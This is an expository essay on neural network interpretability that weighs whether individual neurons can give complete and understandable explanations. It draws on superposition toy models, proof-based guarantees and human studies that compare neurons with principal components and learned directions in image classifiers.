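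The guarantee weakens because the proofs replace whatever the explanation leaves out with the most harmful value it could take. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation, and they use it instead of an average because a guarantee has to hold in the worst case. With a better understanding of the model, a proof can rely less on these worst-case values. In models whose attention followed the simple pattern more closely, the same kind of proof tended to give a tighter guarantee. Without an algebraic trick that exploits how little some parts of the model vary, the sub-cubic proof guaranteed only 34.9% for about the same number of operations.

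The main obstacle was noise, even though the pattern that favours larger numbers is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest in the matrix that determines attention. This matrix is a product of several others. When the researchers simplified each of those separately and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. In reality the errors mostly don't build up like this, but the researchers suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation of why they don't. If so, part of what makes a network work has no explanation that is both short and rigorous.

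These results are the clearest evidence for a trade-off, but they come from a toy task and from models without MLP blocks, which therefore have no neurons in the sense used here. The number of operations is also a poor measure of how hard a proof is for a person to read. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the method promising but note that nobody yet knows how to obtain useful guarantees for much larger models.

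### Three claims about the trade-off

The claim that a more complete explanation is harder to understand in any basis is false for some simple networks. If a network's output just copies one neuron, naming that neuron is both complete and easy to follow. The claim is more plausible for large networks that have learned complicated tasks. Researchers would have evidence for it if completeness rose slowly as they added units in every basis they tried, and if tests showed that people understand explanations less well as they get longer. One such network would refute it if it had a basis in which a few clear units account for nearly all of its behaviour.

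The comparative claim is that some other basis gives explanations that are both more complete and more interpretable than neurons give at equal size. Supporting it requires comparing the two bases on the same layer, with the same number of units, and measuring both completeness and interpretability. Explained variance alone is not enough, since principal components do best on it by construction. The claim is hard to refute because it requires only that some better basis exists. Even if neurons did as well as SAE features, another basis might do better than both.

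The impossibility claim is that no small set of individually labelled neurons can be both complete and interpretable. It is too vague to test until we specify how many neurons count as small, how much completeness is enough, how clear the labels must be, and which inputs the explanation must cover. These choices depend on the explanation's purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that someone who needs guarantees about a critical system may require a far more precise explanation than someone who only wants to steer a model.

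Once the limits are fixed, a single set of neurons that meets them refutes the claim that no such set exists. For explained variance, one can test the claim by sorting the neurons and checking the top $k$. Supporting it is much harder under ablation, because neurons interact and the best set may not consist of the neurons that matter most individually. There are more than 10²⁹ ways to choose ten neurons from 4,096, so a failed search leaves nearly all of these sets untested. The alternative is a general argument that the network spreads its computation too widely for any small set to capture.

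Each claim is a more serious problem for neuron-based explanations than the one before, but none of them implies another. To illustrate this, we can imagine four networks and require an explanation to account for at least 90% of a behaviour with no more than 20 units.

| Network | Completeness with 5, 10 and 20 neurons | Completeness with 5, 10 and 20 units of the best other basis |
|---|---|---|
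| P | 40%, 65%, 92% | 40%, 65%, 92% |
| Q | 40%, 65%, 92% | 70%, 90%, 98% |
| R | 4%, 7%, 12% | 70%, 90%, 98% |
| S | 4%, 7%, 12% | 4%, 7%, 12% |

All four networks show a trade-off, as the general claim predicts. But neurons do as well as anything else in P, so a trade-off alone is not evidence against neurons in particular. The comparative claim holds in Q if people also find the neurons somewhat harder to understand. Even then, 20 neurons reach 92%, so if their labels are clear enough, they give a usable explanation, though a longer one than necessary. Small sets of neurons fail outright only in R and S. Even outright failure is not in itself a reason to switch to another basis, because in S the others fail just as badly.

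### Whether an explanation has to be short

One might object that people understand many things far too long to hold in mind at once. A programmer can work on a million lines of code by reading an outline and opening the parts that matter. An explanation could be layered in the same way. If 1,000 labelled neurons fall into 50 groups of 20, a reader could read the 50 group labels and then the 20 neuron labels in one group, which is 70 labels instead of 1,000.

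This works as long as the groups are fairly self-contained. If the answer to a question depends on small contributions from neurons in all 50 groups, the reader has to examine every group or trust the summaries. Each summary leaves something out, and the noise in Gross and colleagues' proofs shows how hard it can be to rule out that small omissions add up. The outline itself also has to be reasonably complete, and its units are groups. Automatic grouping of neurons may therefore produce a good explanation without refuting the impossibility claim, which concerns individually labelled neurons.

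Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further with their strong principle of explanatory optimism, which holds that humans could understand everything important about an intelligent system's behaviour, given enough time, concise explanations, memory devices and other tools. They present this as a conjecture, without arguing for it. They still expect a good explanation to be relatively short, with a length that grows more slowly than the number of parameters and does not depend on the number of inputs. Tools and time would let a person handle more units, but the full computational record still wouldn't be an explanation.

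A computer can check a proof with 2⁴⁷ operations, which gives a person good reason to trust the result. But the brute-force proof does not show that the model attends to larger numbers and copies them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw a similar contrast with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Such assurance may be enough for some purposes, such as certifying a system before its release, but it does not count as understanding. A prediction test would not distinguish the two if people could use any software they liked, because they could predict every output perfectly by running the network.

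## The argument that neurons are the wrong units

The usual argument for the impossibility claim starts from how networks store information, and it has four premises:

1. A large network represents more features than it has neurons.
2. As a result, many neurons respond to several unrelated features, and many features involve several neurons.
3. A short label for such a neuron is false of part of its activity, and a label that is true of all its activity is long.
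4. Leaving out the neurons that play a small part in a feature leaves out part of the feature.

If all four are true, a small set of neurons with short labels gives an incomplete explanation, and adding the missing neurons and lengthening the labels makes it unreadable. Experiments on tiny artificial models show that a network can store more features than it has neurons and mix them in the way the argument describes. The claim that large networks mix features this way, and heavily enough to ruin neuron-based explanations, is an empirical assumption that could be wrong.

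### Older doubts about single units

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, contrast two ways a network can store things. In a local representation, each thing has its own unit. In a distributed representation, each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. One advantage of distributed representations is that they generalise automatically. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by adjusting the connections of the units active for "chimpanzee", it will also raise its estimate that gorillas like onions, because the gorilla pattern uses many of the same units.

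In the same chapter, Hinton and colleagues warn that people who set a network's connections by hand may be wrong to think they understand it if its behaviour depends on the whole pattern of interacting influences. Paul Smolensky's chapter on interpreting such networks, in the same two-volume collection, *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), argues that concepts correspond to patterns over many units, and that the meaning of a single unit is much finer-grained than any concept people consciously use. On this view, a unit can have a precise meaning for which there is no ordinary word.

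Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared neurons directly with other directions. Writing $\phi(x)$ for a layer's activity on image $x$, they looked for the held-out images that maximise

$$\langle \phi(x), v \rangle$$

where $v$ is a direction in activation space. If $v$ is the axis of one neuron, this is the usual method of collecting a neuron's top images. They repeated it with random directions. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the top images for one neuron shared a rounded lower stroke, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. The results for AlexNet, an early classifier of photographs, were similar. They concluded that the neuron basis is no better than a random one for inspecting a layer, and that the space as a whole carries the meaning.

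This evidence does not fully support the conclusion. The researchers judged a few rows of images by eye and looked only at the strongest responses. If a layer responds similarly to similar images, the images that score highest along almost any direction will resemble one another, so both neurons and random directions will look more meaningful than they are. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites a contrary finding that the directions of single units match meaningful concepts more closely than random directions do.

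Neither result explains why training would produce neurons that mix unrelated features. Elhage and colleagues proposed that mixing lets a network represent more features than it has neurons, and called this superposition. According to LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, van Gelder had already used the word in 1991 to define distributed representation. His sense is broader because it covers any scheme in which the same units represent several things at once, even if the features do not outnumber the units.

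### A model that stores more features than it has dimensions

Elhage and colleagues could not count the features of a real network, so they made up data in which the features are known. Each input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, one per feature. A feature is absent, with a value of 0, with probability $S$, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The model compresses the list into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and tries to rebuild it:

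$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

Column $i$ of $W$, written $W_i$, is the direction in which the model stores feature $i$. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to reduce the loss

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

where $I_i$ is the importance that the researchers assign to feature $i$.

To see when sharing space pays off, suppose that only feature $i$ is present, with a value of 1. The loss is then

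$$I_i\left(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(\|W_i\|^2 + b_i)\right)^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j \cdot W_i + b_j)^2$$

The first term penalises failure to recover the feature that is present, and the second penalises interference, which means reading features that are absent. ReLU turns negative readings into zero, so two features cause no interference if their directions point away from each other. A slightly negative bias $b_j$ can also remove small positive readings. Without the ReLU, negative overlaps would add as much to the loss as positive ones. Representing more features than there are dimensions would then never lower the loss, so the model would keep only the most important features, much as principal component analysis does.

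When several features are present at once, their overlaps distort the reading of each one. How often this happens depends on sparsity, which is the probability $S$ that a feature is absent. With three features and $S$ = 0.9, exactly one feature is present in 24.3% of inputs, two in 2.7% and all three in 0.1%. The model can therefore do badly on inputs with several features without much effect on its overall performance.

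Training confirmed this. With five features and two dimensions, the model kept only the two most important features when all five were always present. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI each reproduced some of the basic experiments, although the Redwood group found that the conditions for superposition vary a lot with the nonlinearity.

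Geometry leaves plenty of room for this. A space of $m$ dimensions has only $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $m$. The number of features that a model can recover is much smaller. Using a result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, Elhage and colleagues estimate that $m$ must be at least proportional to

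$$n\,(1-S)\log\frac{1}{1-S}$$

For a given sparsity, the maximum number of features is proportional to the number of dimensions. If each feature appears in 1% of inputs rather than 10%, the maximum rises fivefold.

### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest interesting case fits on a page. Suppose a model has to store three features, "sails", "bicycles" and "clocks", in two numbers. It gives them directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another:

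$$W_{\text{sails}} = (1,\ 0), \quad W_{\text{bicycles}} = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad W_{\text{clocks}} = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the other two. To store an input, the model adds the directions of the features present. To read a feature back, it takes the dot product of the stored point with that feature's direction and applies the ReLU. All biases are 0.

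| Present, at strength 1 | Stored point | Sails, bicycles, clocks before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sails | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Bicycles | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Sails and bicycles | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The model recovers any feature perfectly when it is the only one present. When two equally strong features are present, each reading is half of what it should be. If the second feature is only half as strong as the first, its reading is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so it is not detected. When all three are present at equal strength, their directions cancel and the model cannot distinguish the input from a blank one.

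Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. Suppose the three features are equally important, and each is present with probability $p$, independently of the others and always at strength 1. The model could instead give two features a dimension each and always output the average value for the third. Or it could give one feature its own dimension and store the other two in opposite directions along the remaining dimension.

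| Arrangement | Average loss | At p = 0.1 | At p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stored, one ignored | p(1 − p) | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| One separate, two opposite | 2p² | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Three at 120 degrees | 1.5p² + 1.5p³ | 0.0165 | 0.56 |

All three arrangements have the same loss when $p$ is 1/3. Below that, the triangle has the lowest loss, and above it, ignoring a feature does. Elhage and colleagues found similarly abrupt switches between arrangements in their trained models, and compared them to phase changes in physics.

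### When the hidden layer has a nonlinearity of its own

The two stored numbers in this example are not neurons, because the ReLU acts only on the output. Rotating all three directions together would not change any reading, so asking what the first coordinate responds to is pointless. The model shows that a layer can hold more features than it has dimensions, but not what happens to neurons when it does.

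To turn the coordinates into neurons, Elhage and colleagues also applied a ReLU to the hidden layer, so that $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$. The triangle no longer works, because the stored point for clocks has two negative coordinates. Both become 0, and the feature is lost. The point for bicycles has one negative coordinate, which also becomes 0, so its reading falls from 1 to 0.75. The directions now have to fit the axes, because rotating them changes which coordinates the ReLU sets to 0.

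Training produced other arrangements, including one in which two neurons represent three features with a kind of binary code. In a version with simple numbers, sails have the direction (1, 1), bicycles (1, −1) and clocks (−1, 1). The reading for sails has a bias of −1, and the other two readings have a bias of 0.

| Present, at strength 1 | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sails, bicycles, clocks as read |
|---|---|---|---|
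| Sails | 1 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Bicycles | 1 | 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Clocks | 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Sails and bicycles | 2 | 0 | 1, 2, 0 |
| Bicycles and clocks | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

In this example, neuron 1 responds to sails and to bicycles, so the label "sails" is wrong for every photograph of a bicycle. Sails also involve both neurons. If an explanation of a photograph of sails keeps neuron 1 and sets neuron 2 to zero, the readings become 0, 1, 0, and the model classifies the photograph as a bicycle.

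Neurons do not always end up like this. In models with ten features and five neurons, each neuron represented a single feature when features were present in at least half of the inputs. When features were present in between 20% and 50% of inputs, three neurons represented one feature each, and the other two shared three features. At 4% or below, each of the ten features corresponded to a different pair of neurons. The researchers trained 1,000 models for each setting and showed the best, so a single training run might produce less tidy patterns.

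The hidden ReLU in that experiment only hinders the computation, and trained models bypass it where possible. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained another model to output the absolute value of each feature, a task that needs the ReLU. The direct method uses two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, so the model's 40 neurons could handle only 20 of its 100 features this way. When each feature was present in 30% of inputs, each neuron handled a single feature. At 1%, some neurons were highly polysemantic, while those for the most important features tended to handle only one. At 0.1%, every neuron was highly polysemantic.

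### Counting the features of a real network

The premise that large networks have more features than neurons rests on plausibility. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models store information about many people of modest prominence, presumably more people than they have neurons. But a network can represent many things with few features. In an example they borrow from neuroscience, sixteen items combine four shapes with four colours. A network could use sixteen neurons, one per item, but it needs only eight, one per shape and one per colour. It would then have no more features than neurons. Similarly, twenty independent yes-or-no properties are enough to tell a million people apart. This reply is only partly convincing, because such properties don't determine arbitrary facts about a person, such as a birthplace, and a network may need a feature specific to that person to store them.

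The count also depends on how a feature is defined. *Toy Models of Superposition* provisionally defines it as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and describes this definition as slightly circular. The definition also makes it hard to test whether uncounted features exist, since finding them would require training the larger network.

Some observations of real networks match what the toy models of superposition predict. In the image classifier InceptionV1, polysemantic neurons become more common in later layers, where features are probably rarer (a floppy ear is less common than an edge). Neurons in the first MLP layer of a language model are often extremely polysemantic, which would make sense if they distinguish between rare readings of the same word. But other causes could produce these patterns, and nobody had a statistical test for superposition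 or a complete list of any real network's features to check against.

The amount of superposition depends on how a network is trained as well as on the data. In toy models with 1,000 features, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that changing the weight decay, a training setting that usually pulls weights towards zero, changed how many features the model represented. The models tended to represent more frequent features better. Two networks of the same size trained on the same data might therefore differ in how well neurons explain them. Some researchers train networks specifically to reduce superposition.

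### What pulls features towards neurons, and what else mixes them

Even when neurons are scarce, a network has a reason to give some features their own. An elementwise nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so nonlinear processing of a feature is easiest when no other feature shares its neuron. Suppose a network has to respond only to the part of feature $a$ that exceeds 1. A neuron that computes ReLU($a$ − 1) does this exactly. A neuron that computes ReLU($a$ + $b$ − 1) also responds when $b$ is large, so other neurons have to correct it. This is why the neuron basis is privileged, and why the toy models gave features their own neurons when features were common.

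Features in real networks also tend to align with single neurons. Bau and colleagues found units that match the concept "tree" in networks that learned to classify or generate scenes and were never given "tree" as a label. This tendency seems to be stronger in some networks than in others. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, measured closer alignment with single neurons in the image classifier VGG16 than in ResNet50. The privileged-basis argument therefore refutes the idea that neurons are arbitrary directions, but it does not show that most neurons represent only one concept.

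Polysemantic neurons can also arise when there are enough neurons for every feature. Suppose two features $a$ and $b$ lie between 0 and 1, and two ReLU neurons compute

$$n_1 = 5 + a + b, \qquad n_2 = 5 + a - b$$

Both sums are always positive, so the ReLU never changes them, and the next layer can recover both features exactly:

$$a = \tfrac{1}{2}(n_1 + n_2) - 5, \qquad b = \tfrac{1}{2}(n_1 - n_2)$$

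Each neuron responds to both features, even though there are only two features and they don't interfere. The constants make the neurons behave linearly, so nothing favours the neuron basis any more. This can happen in training. When Elhage and colleagues allowed biases in the hidden layer of their first ReLU model, the biases all became positive and the neurons behaved linearly.

Polysemantic neurons therefore do not prove that a network has more features than neurons. The features may only be rotated away from the neuron axes, in which case another basis of the same size will separate them perfectly. If the layer is in superposition, no basis of that size can do this, and separating the features requires a larger set of overlapping directions.

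Even the right directions do not remove all mixing of features. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) notes that under superposition, some feature directions must themselves be polysemantic. In the pentagon arrangement, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature of strength 1 produces a reading of about 0.31 along each neighbour's direction until a bias removes it. The argument against neurons is therefore partly an argument against any description that uses only directions. The claim that neurons are worse units than other directions needs evidence that another set of directions mixes features less.

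### Labels for neurons that mix features

How well a label describes a neuron depends on how many features the neuron responds to and how strongly it responds to each. A neuron with two features can still have a short label, such as "sails or bicycles", but a label listing forty would be too long to use. The toy models show that neurons of both kinds can exist in the same layer, but we cannot infer from them how many of each a language model has.

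Many neurons in the absolute-value model had one primary feature with a large weight and one or more secondary features with smaller weights. Their highest activations came almost entirely from the primary feature. A label based on top examples would be right about those activations but wrong about many weaker ones. Elhage and colleagues note that this pattern closely resembles what researchers have seen in language models.

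A neuron with several meanings may be less of a problem when explaining a single input, because sparse features rarely occur together and so usually only one of the meanings applies. If a photograph contains sails and no bicycles, the reader only needs to know that neuron 1 is active because of the sails. But someone has to work out which meaning applies, and nobody can use a label that changes from photograph to photograph to predict the network's behaviour on the next one.

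A different objection is that some neurons only seem to mix features. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, define a concept as a set of inputs, so the inputs that activate a unit always form one concept, and the unit is polysemantic only relative to the concepts people have words for. Their units are SAE features, but the point applies equally to neurons. They cite Cammarata (2026), who argues that neurons that appear polysemantic often detect a single coherent pattern. If so, a person might learn the pattern from examples and name it, much as participants in Borowski and colleagues' experiment could recognise what activates a channel without a label. This would not help with the binary code above, because sails and bicycles have nothing in common except that they activate the same neuron.

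### Neurons that play a small part

A feature can involve every neuron in a layer and still depend mostly on one. Suppose a feature's direction has length 1 and the next layer measures the feature by taking a dot product with that direction, as in the toy model. A neuron with weight $w$ then contributes a fraction $w^2$ of the result. If 100 neurons have equal weights of 0.1, each contributes 1%, so a short explanation that names ten of them covers only 10% of the result. But if one neuron has a weight of 0.9 and the other 99 have weights of about 0.044, an explanation that names only the first neuron covers 81%.

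Even in the toy models' sparsest setting with five neurons, each feature needed only two of them, which does not suggest that features spread evenly over whole layers. Small groups can distinguish many features, since 1,000 neurons form 499,500 different pairs. Zhang and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind for their units, but they caution that different groups do not necessarily respond to different sets of inputs. An explanation of one feature could therefore be short if it labels the pair instead of the two neurons separately, although labelled groups do not refute the impossibility claim.

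Some neurons have effects that you would not expect from their labels. In the absolute-value model, Elhage and colleagues found neurons that store two features with unequal weights, such as 2 and −½, and read them out with the reciprocal weights, ½ and 2. When the first feature is 1 and the second is 0, the neuron's activation is 2, so the first feature is correctly read as 2 × ½ = 1, but the second is falsely read as 2 × 2 = 4. Another neuron cancels this error by strongly suppressing the second feature whenever the first is active. An explanation that kept the storing neuron and dropped the cancelling one would predict a large output that never occurs.

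Whether omissions like this ruin an explanation depends on how many there are and whether their effects add up or cancel out. If a behaviour uses five features and each depends mainly on two neurons, ten neurons may cover most of it. If it uses 500 features, the explanation would be far too long to read even without superposition, when each neuron represents a single feature. Toy models cannot show which case applies to a large network, because researchers choose how many features the toy models have, how rare those features are and how many neurons have to hold them. For a large network, researchers have to remove the neurons that an explanation leaves out and measure what changes.

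## Neurons compared with other directions in image networks

Researchers can test whether neurons are worse units than other directions by describing the same network both ways and comparing the results. Dey and colleagues did this with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They measured the completeness and interpretability of its neurons and its principal components, and concluded that the neurons do worse on both. This is direct evidence that neurons are worse units, at least in this one network.

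The journal version appeared in 2025, but Dey (2021) had already reported in a University of Waterloo thesis, *Studying CNN representations through activation dimensionality reduction and visualization*, that principal components explain AlexNet more completely and more clearly than neurons do.

### Principal components in AlexNet

The researchers gave the network the photographs in ImageNet, the large labelled collection used to train AlexNet, and recorded one activation vector per photograph in each layer. In convolutional layers, they used one random position per photograph, as in their 2020 paper. They recorded the values before the nonlinearity, so their units are not quite neurons in the sense used here.

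To show what a direction represents, they chose points along it, from the lowest observed value to the highest, and found the image patches whose activation vectors were closest to each point. The resulting row of patches should change gradually from left to right, for example from smooth surfaces to rough ones.

In fc1, AlexNet's first fully connected layer, Dey and colleagues found that the first 42 principal components explain 80% of the variance. It takes 2,782 of the layer's 4,096 neurons to explain as much.

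They also ablated the directions one after another and measured how accurately AlexNet still classified ImageNet photographs. In most layers, removing the highest-variance components reduced accuracy more than removing the highest-variance neurons.

In the interpretability test, 22 people saw two versions of each row of patches, one in the correct order and one shuffled, and had to pick the version that changed coherently from left to right. In every layer, they did better on average with principal components than with neurons. The difference was largest in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers.

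### How much of the variance gap is informative

Principal components by construction explain at least as much variance as the same number of neurons, so only the size of the gap is informative about AlexNet. That size depends entirely on how strongly the neurons are correlated. If no two neurons in a layer were correlated, the principal components would explain exactly as much variance as the neurons.

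For example, suppose two neurons each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is $r \ge 0$. The principal components are the two diagonals, with variances of $1 + r$ and $1 - r$. The first component therefore explains $(1 + r)/2$ of the total variance, while either neuron explains 1/2, whatever the correlation.

But we can also use one neuron's activation to predict the other's. The best linear prediction explains a fraction $r^2$ of the other neuron's variance, so one neuron accounts for $(1 + r^2)/2$ of the total variance.

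| Correlation | Top component | One neuron, by the usual formula | One neuron, also used to predict the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50% | 62.5% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 50% | 90.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 100% |

In the last row, the component looks twice as good as a neuron but contains no extra information.

If all 4,096 neurons in fc1 had the same variance, it would take 3,277 of them to reach 80% of the total variance, even if they were all copies of one another. The actual figure of 2,782 is not far below that, so it mostly reflects that many neurons vary by similar amounts. The much smaller figure of 42 shows that the neurons are highly correlated.

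The smallest number of neurons from which a person could linearly predict 80% of the layer's variance is between 42 and 2,782. It can't be lower than 42, because no set of neurons does better than the same number of principal components, and it can't be higher than 2,782, because that many neurons explain 80% without any predictions. If the layer consisted of 42 groups of identical neurons, one neuron from each group would be enough. We can't determine from the two published counts whether the true number is closer to 50 or to 2,000.

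This matters for the impossibility claim because 2,782 labels would be far too many for anyone to follow, but a person might be able to follow 50. However, predicting the rest of the layer from 50 neurons would require weights as well as labels, and those weights would be part of the explanation. The weights would be simple only if the neurons fell into groups whose members respond to the same thing.

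Correlation also complicates the ablation result. Suppose the next layer adds up two identical neurons, both with an activation of 3. Zero ablation of one neuron lowers the sum from 6 to 3, while zero ablation of their shared component lowers it to 0, because this amounts to removing both neurons. Ablation is therefore not entirely independent evidence. Removing equal amounts of variance, instead of equal numbers of directions, would better show whether components matter more to the network for some other reason.

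Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues that methods such as principal component analysis and SAEs are likely to find features that describe the statistics of a layer's activity, which may not be the features that the model's computations use. The ablation curves partly address this worry, because removing the top principal components would have done little harm if they were irrelevant to those computations. But a component might combine several features that the network uses separately, and removing it would damage all of them at once. A steep fall in accuracy therefore shows that something along that direction matters, but not that the network uses the direction as a single unit.

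### What sampling before the ReLU changes

A ReLU sets every negative value to 0. If a neuron's summed input ranges from −9 to −1, that input may have a high variance, but the neuron's activation is always 0. Variance measured before the ReLU therefore includes variation that never reaches the rest of the network.

It can also make a layer look simpler than it is. For example, two edge detectors, one for edges darker on the left and one for edges darker on the right, might have incoming sums that are always opposite.

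| Sums before the ReLU | Activations after the ReLU |
|---|---|
| 2 and −2 | 2 and 0 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| −2 and 2 | 0 and 2 |

If the three cases are equally common, one principal component explains all the variance before the ReLU. After the ReLU, the best component explains only 75%, and a second explains the rest. Each neuron explains half the variance both before and after, so the best component has a smaller advantage for the activations that the next layer receives. The figures of 42 and 2,782 therefore might not apply to neurons as they are usually defined. This example doesn't show how large the effect is in AlexNet, and other correlations could produce a different result.

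### What the 22 participants were judging

Asking people to spot a shuffled sequence doesn't require them to agree on a label, but it is quite an indirect test of understanding. A participant could get the order right because the patches gradually become darker, without knowing what else they have in common.

The method for choosing patches may also have put neurons at a disadvantage. Moving to a point on one neuron's axis changes only that neuron's value. If that neuron is strongly correlated with others, real images may never produce activity near that point.

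For example, suppose that 100 neurons always have the same value. No image can then produce a value of 4 in one neuron and 0 in the other 99. The closest activity that an image can produce has all 100 neurons at 0.04. A row of patches meant to show the neuron rising from 0 to 4 would therefore show it rising only from 0 to 0.04, and anyone would struggle to see the order. Patches along the shared component would cover the whole range.

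Real neurons are less correlated than this, so the effect should be weaker, but it favours principal components wherever it occurs. The researchers avoided the usual top-activating images because these make it harder to isolate the effect of a single direction. That is a reasonable choice for studying directions, but it means the participants didn't see neurons as most neuron-based explanations present them.

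### Why high variance does not guarantee the right directions

Principal components must be perpendicular to one another, so they may not match the properties that matter in an image, which need not be perpendicular. Dey and colleagues encountered this problem in their 2020 paper. They built 28 artificial filters like those in the first layer of an image classifier. Each filter responded to edges of a particular frequency (how closely they are spaced), angle and phase (which side is dark), so the researchers knew which properties a good method should find.

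Principal components recovered frequency and phase but not angle, whether the researchers used three components or six. Independent component analysis recovered all three properties. It looks for directions whose coordinates vary independently, and it doesn't require the directions to be perpendicular. The researchers suspected that principal components missed angle because they have to be perpendicular.

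They then looked for seven properties, such as edge angle and green/red contrast, in the first two layers of InceptionV1. With 16 components, principal component analysis missed two properties in the first layer and one in the second, while independent component analysis again found them all. The researchers judged by eye whether a component matched a property, and warned that this could introduce confirmation bias.

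The list of expected properties came from an earlier study that had sorted the neurons of these layers into families by hand. The individual neurons were clear enough to provide the expected answers, which is some evidence that neurons are good units in early layers, where they detect edges and colours.

Angle is also awkward for any method that describes a layer with straight lines. Stripes look the same after a 180-degree turn, so their angles form a closed loop. Suppose a layer represents stripes at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees by the points (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The first coordinate separates 0 from 90 degrees, but it is 0 for both 45 and 135, so a label for that direction alone would leave out half of the angles. Independent component analysis has the same limitation. It passed the test because the researchers only needed to see the angle change along a component.

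Explained variance is a poor guide to choosing a basis, because the basis with the highest possible explained variance was not the best at finding properties that the researchers already knew were there. These results still do not show that neurons are a good basis.

### How far a result about AlexNet reaches

Dey and colleagues limit their recommendation to "networks like AlexNet". Their online demonstration also shows principal components for two ResNets (a later family of convolutional networks) and a vision transformer, but no neurons from those networks for comparison.

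AlexNet's training may have made the gap in fc1 unusually large. It used dropout, which switches off a random half of the neurons in that layer at each training step. Because any neuron may be switched off, training favours spreading the same information over several, which tends to make them correlated. If dropout explains much of the gap, the figure of 42 components reflects this training method more than neural networks in general.

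### Learned directions in two later networks

Colin and colleagues avoided several of these difficulties. They studied ResNet50 and VGG16, recorded activations after the ReLU, and recruited 481 people online. They used Borowski and colleagues' forced-choice test, with photographs as the reference images.

Instead of principal components, they used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a layer's activity as

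$$A \approx ZD^{T}$$

Each row of $A$ is the activity for one image, each column of $D$ is a learned direction, and each row of $Z$ lists how much of each direction the image contains. No entry in $Z$ or $D$ may be negative, so an image's activity is a sum of directions that never cancel. Researchers call $D$ a dictionary.

The same technique had found none of the three known properties in Dey and colleagues' artificial filters. That test checked for a gradual change along each direction, whereas the forced-choice test checks whether the images at the top of the scale share a recognisable pattern, so a basis can do well on one test and poorly on the other.

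The researchers sampled 80 neurons from each network and matched each one with its own direction. To find that direction, they took the 300 images that most strongly activated the neuron, learned ten directions from the whole layer's activity on those images, and chose the one that was most often the strongest. If a neuron responds mainly to sails and sometimes to bicycles, this procedure should pick out a direction for sails.

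| Experiment | Network | Accuracy with neurons | Accuracy with learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II, with the control described below | ResNet50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III, with the same control | VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Between 129 and 133 participants in each experiment passed the checks for attention and basic competence. Each figure has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points, and all three differences are statistically significant.

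These differences are not large, however. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* had used the same test on ResNet50's neurons, and its participants scored about 83%, nearly as high as participants scored with learned directions in Colin and colleagues' Experiment I. The two studies used slightly different units and different people, so the scores are not strictly comparable. But the neurons' scores differed between the two studies by about as much as the scores for neurons and learned directions differed within Experiment I.

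In absolute terms, most neurons did reasonably well. The average score was above 75% in every experiment, which would have been impossible if participants had been guessing on half of the neurons, even with perfect scores on the rest. Colin and colleagues also cite *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024), which replaced human participants with an automated measure of image similarity. It found that most models have many interpretable units and differ mainly in how many highly uninterpretable ones they have.

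This is consistent with some neurons being easy to interpret and others impossible to interpret, so that the average describes neither group well. A neuron-based explanation could then succeed or fail depending on which neurons matter for the behaviour being explained.

### Solving the test without finding the pattern

Colin and colleagues noticed that participants could sometimes choose the right photograph without understanding the unit. In one trial, participants could easily tell from the photographs that barely activated a neuron that it did not detect monkeys. They could therefore reject the query image showing a monkey, even though it was hard to say what the strongly activating photographs had in common.

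To prevent this, the researchers matched the categories of the strongly and weakly activating photographs in Experiments II and III. If the strongly activating photographs showed certain kinds of animal, they searched the 400 most weakly activating photographs for the same kinds. When they couldn't find enough, they used broader categories, such as dogs in general instead of a single breed. This worked for all but one unit, which they excluded.

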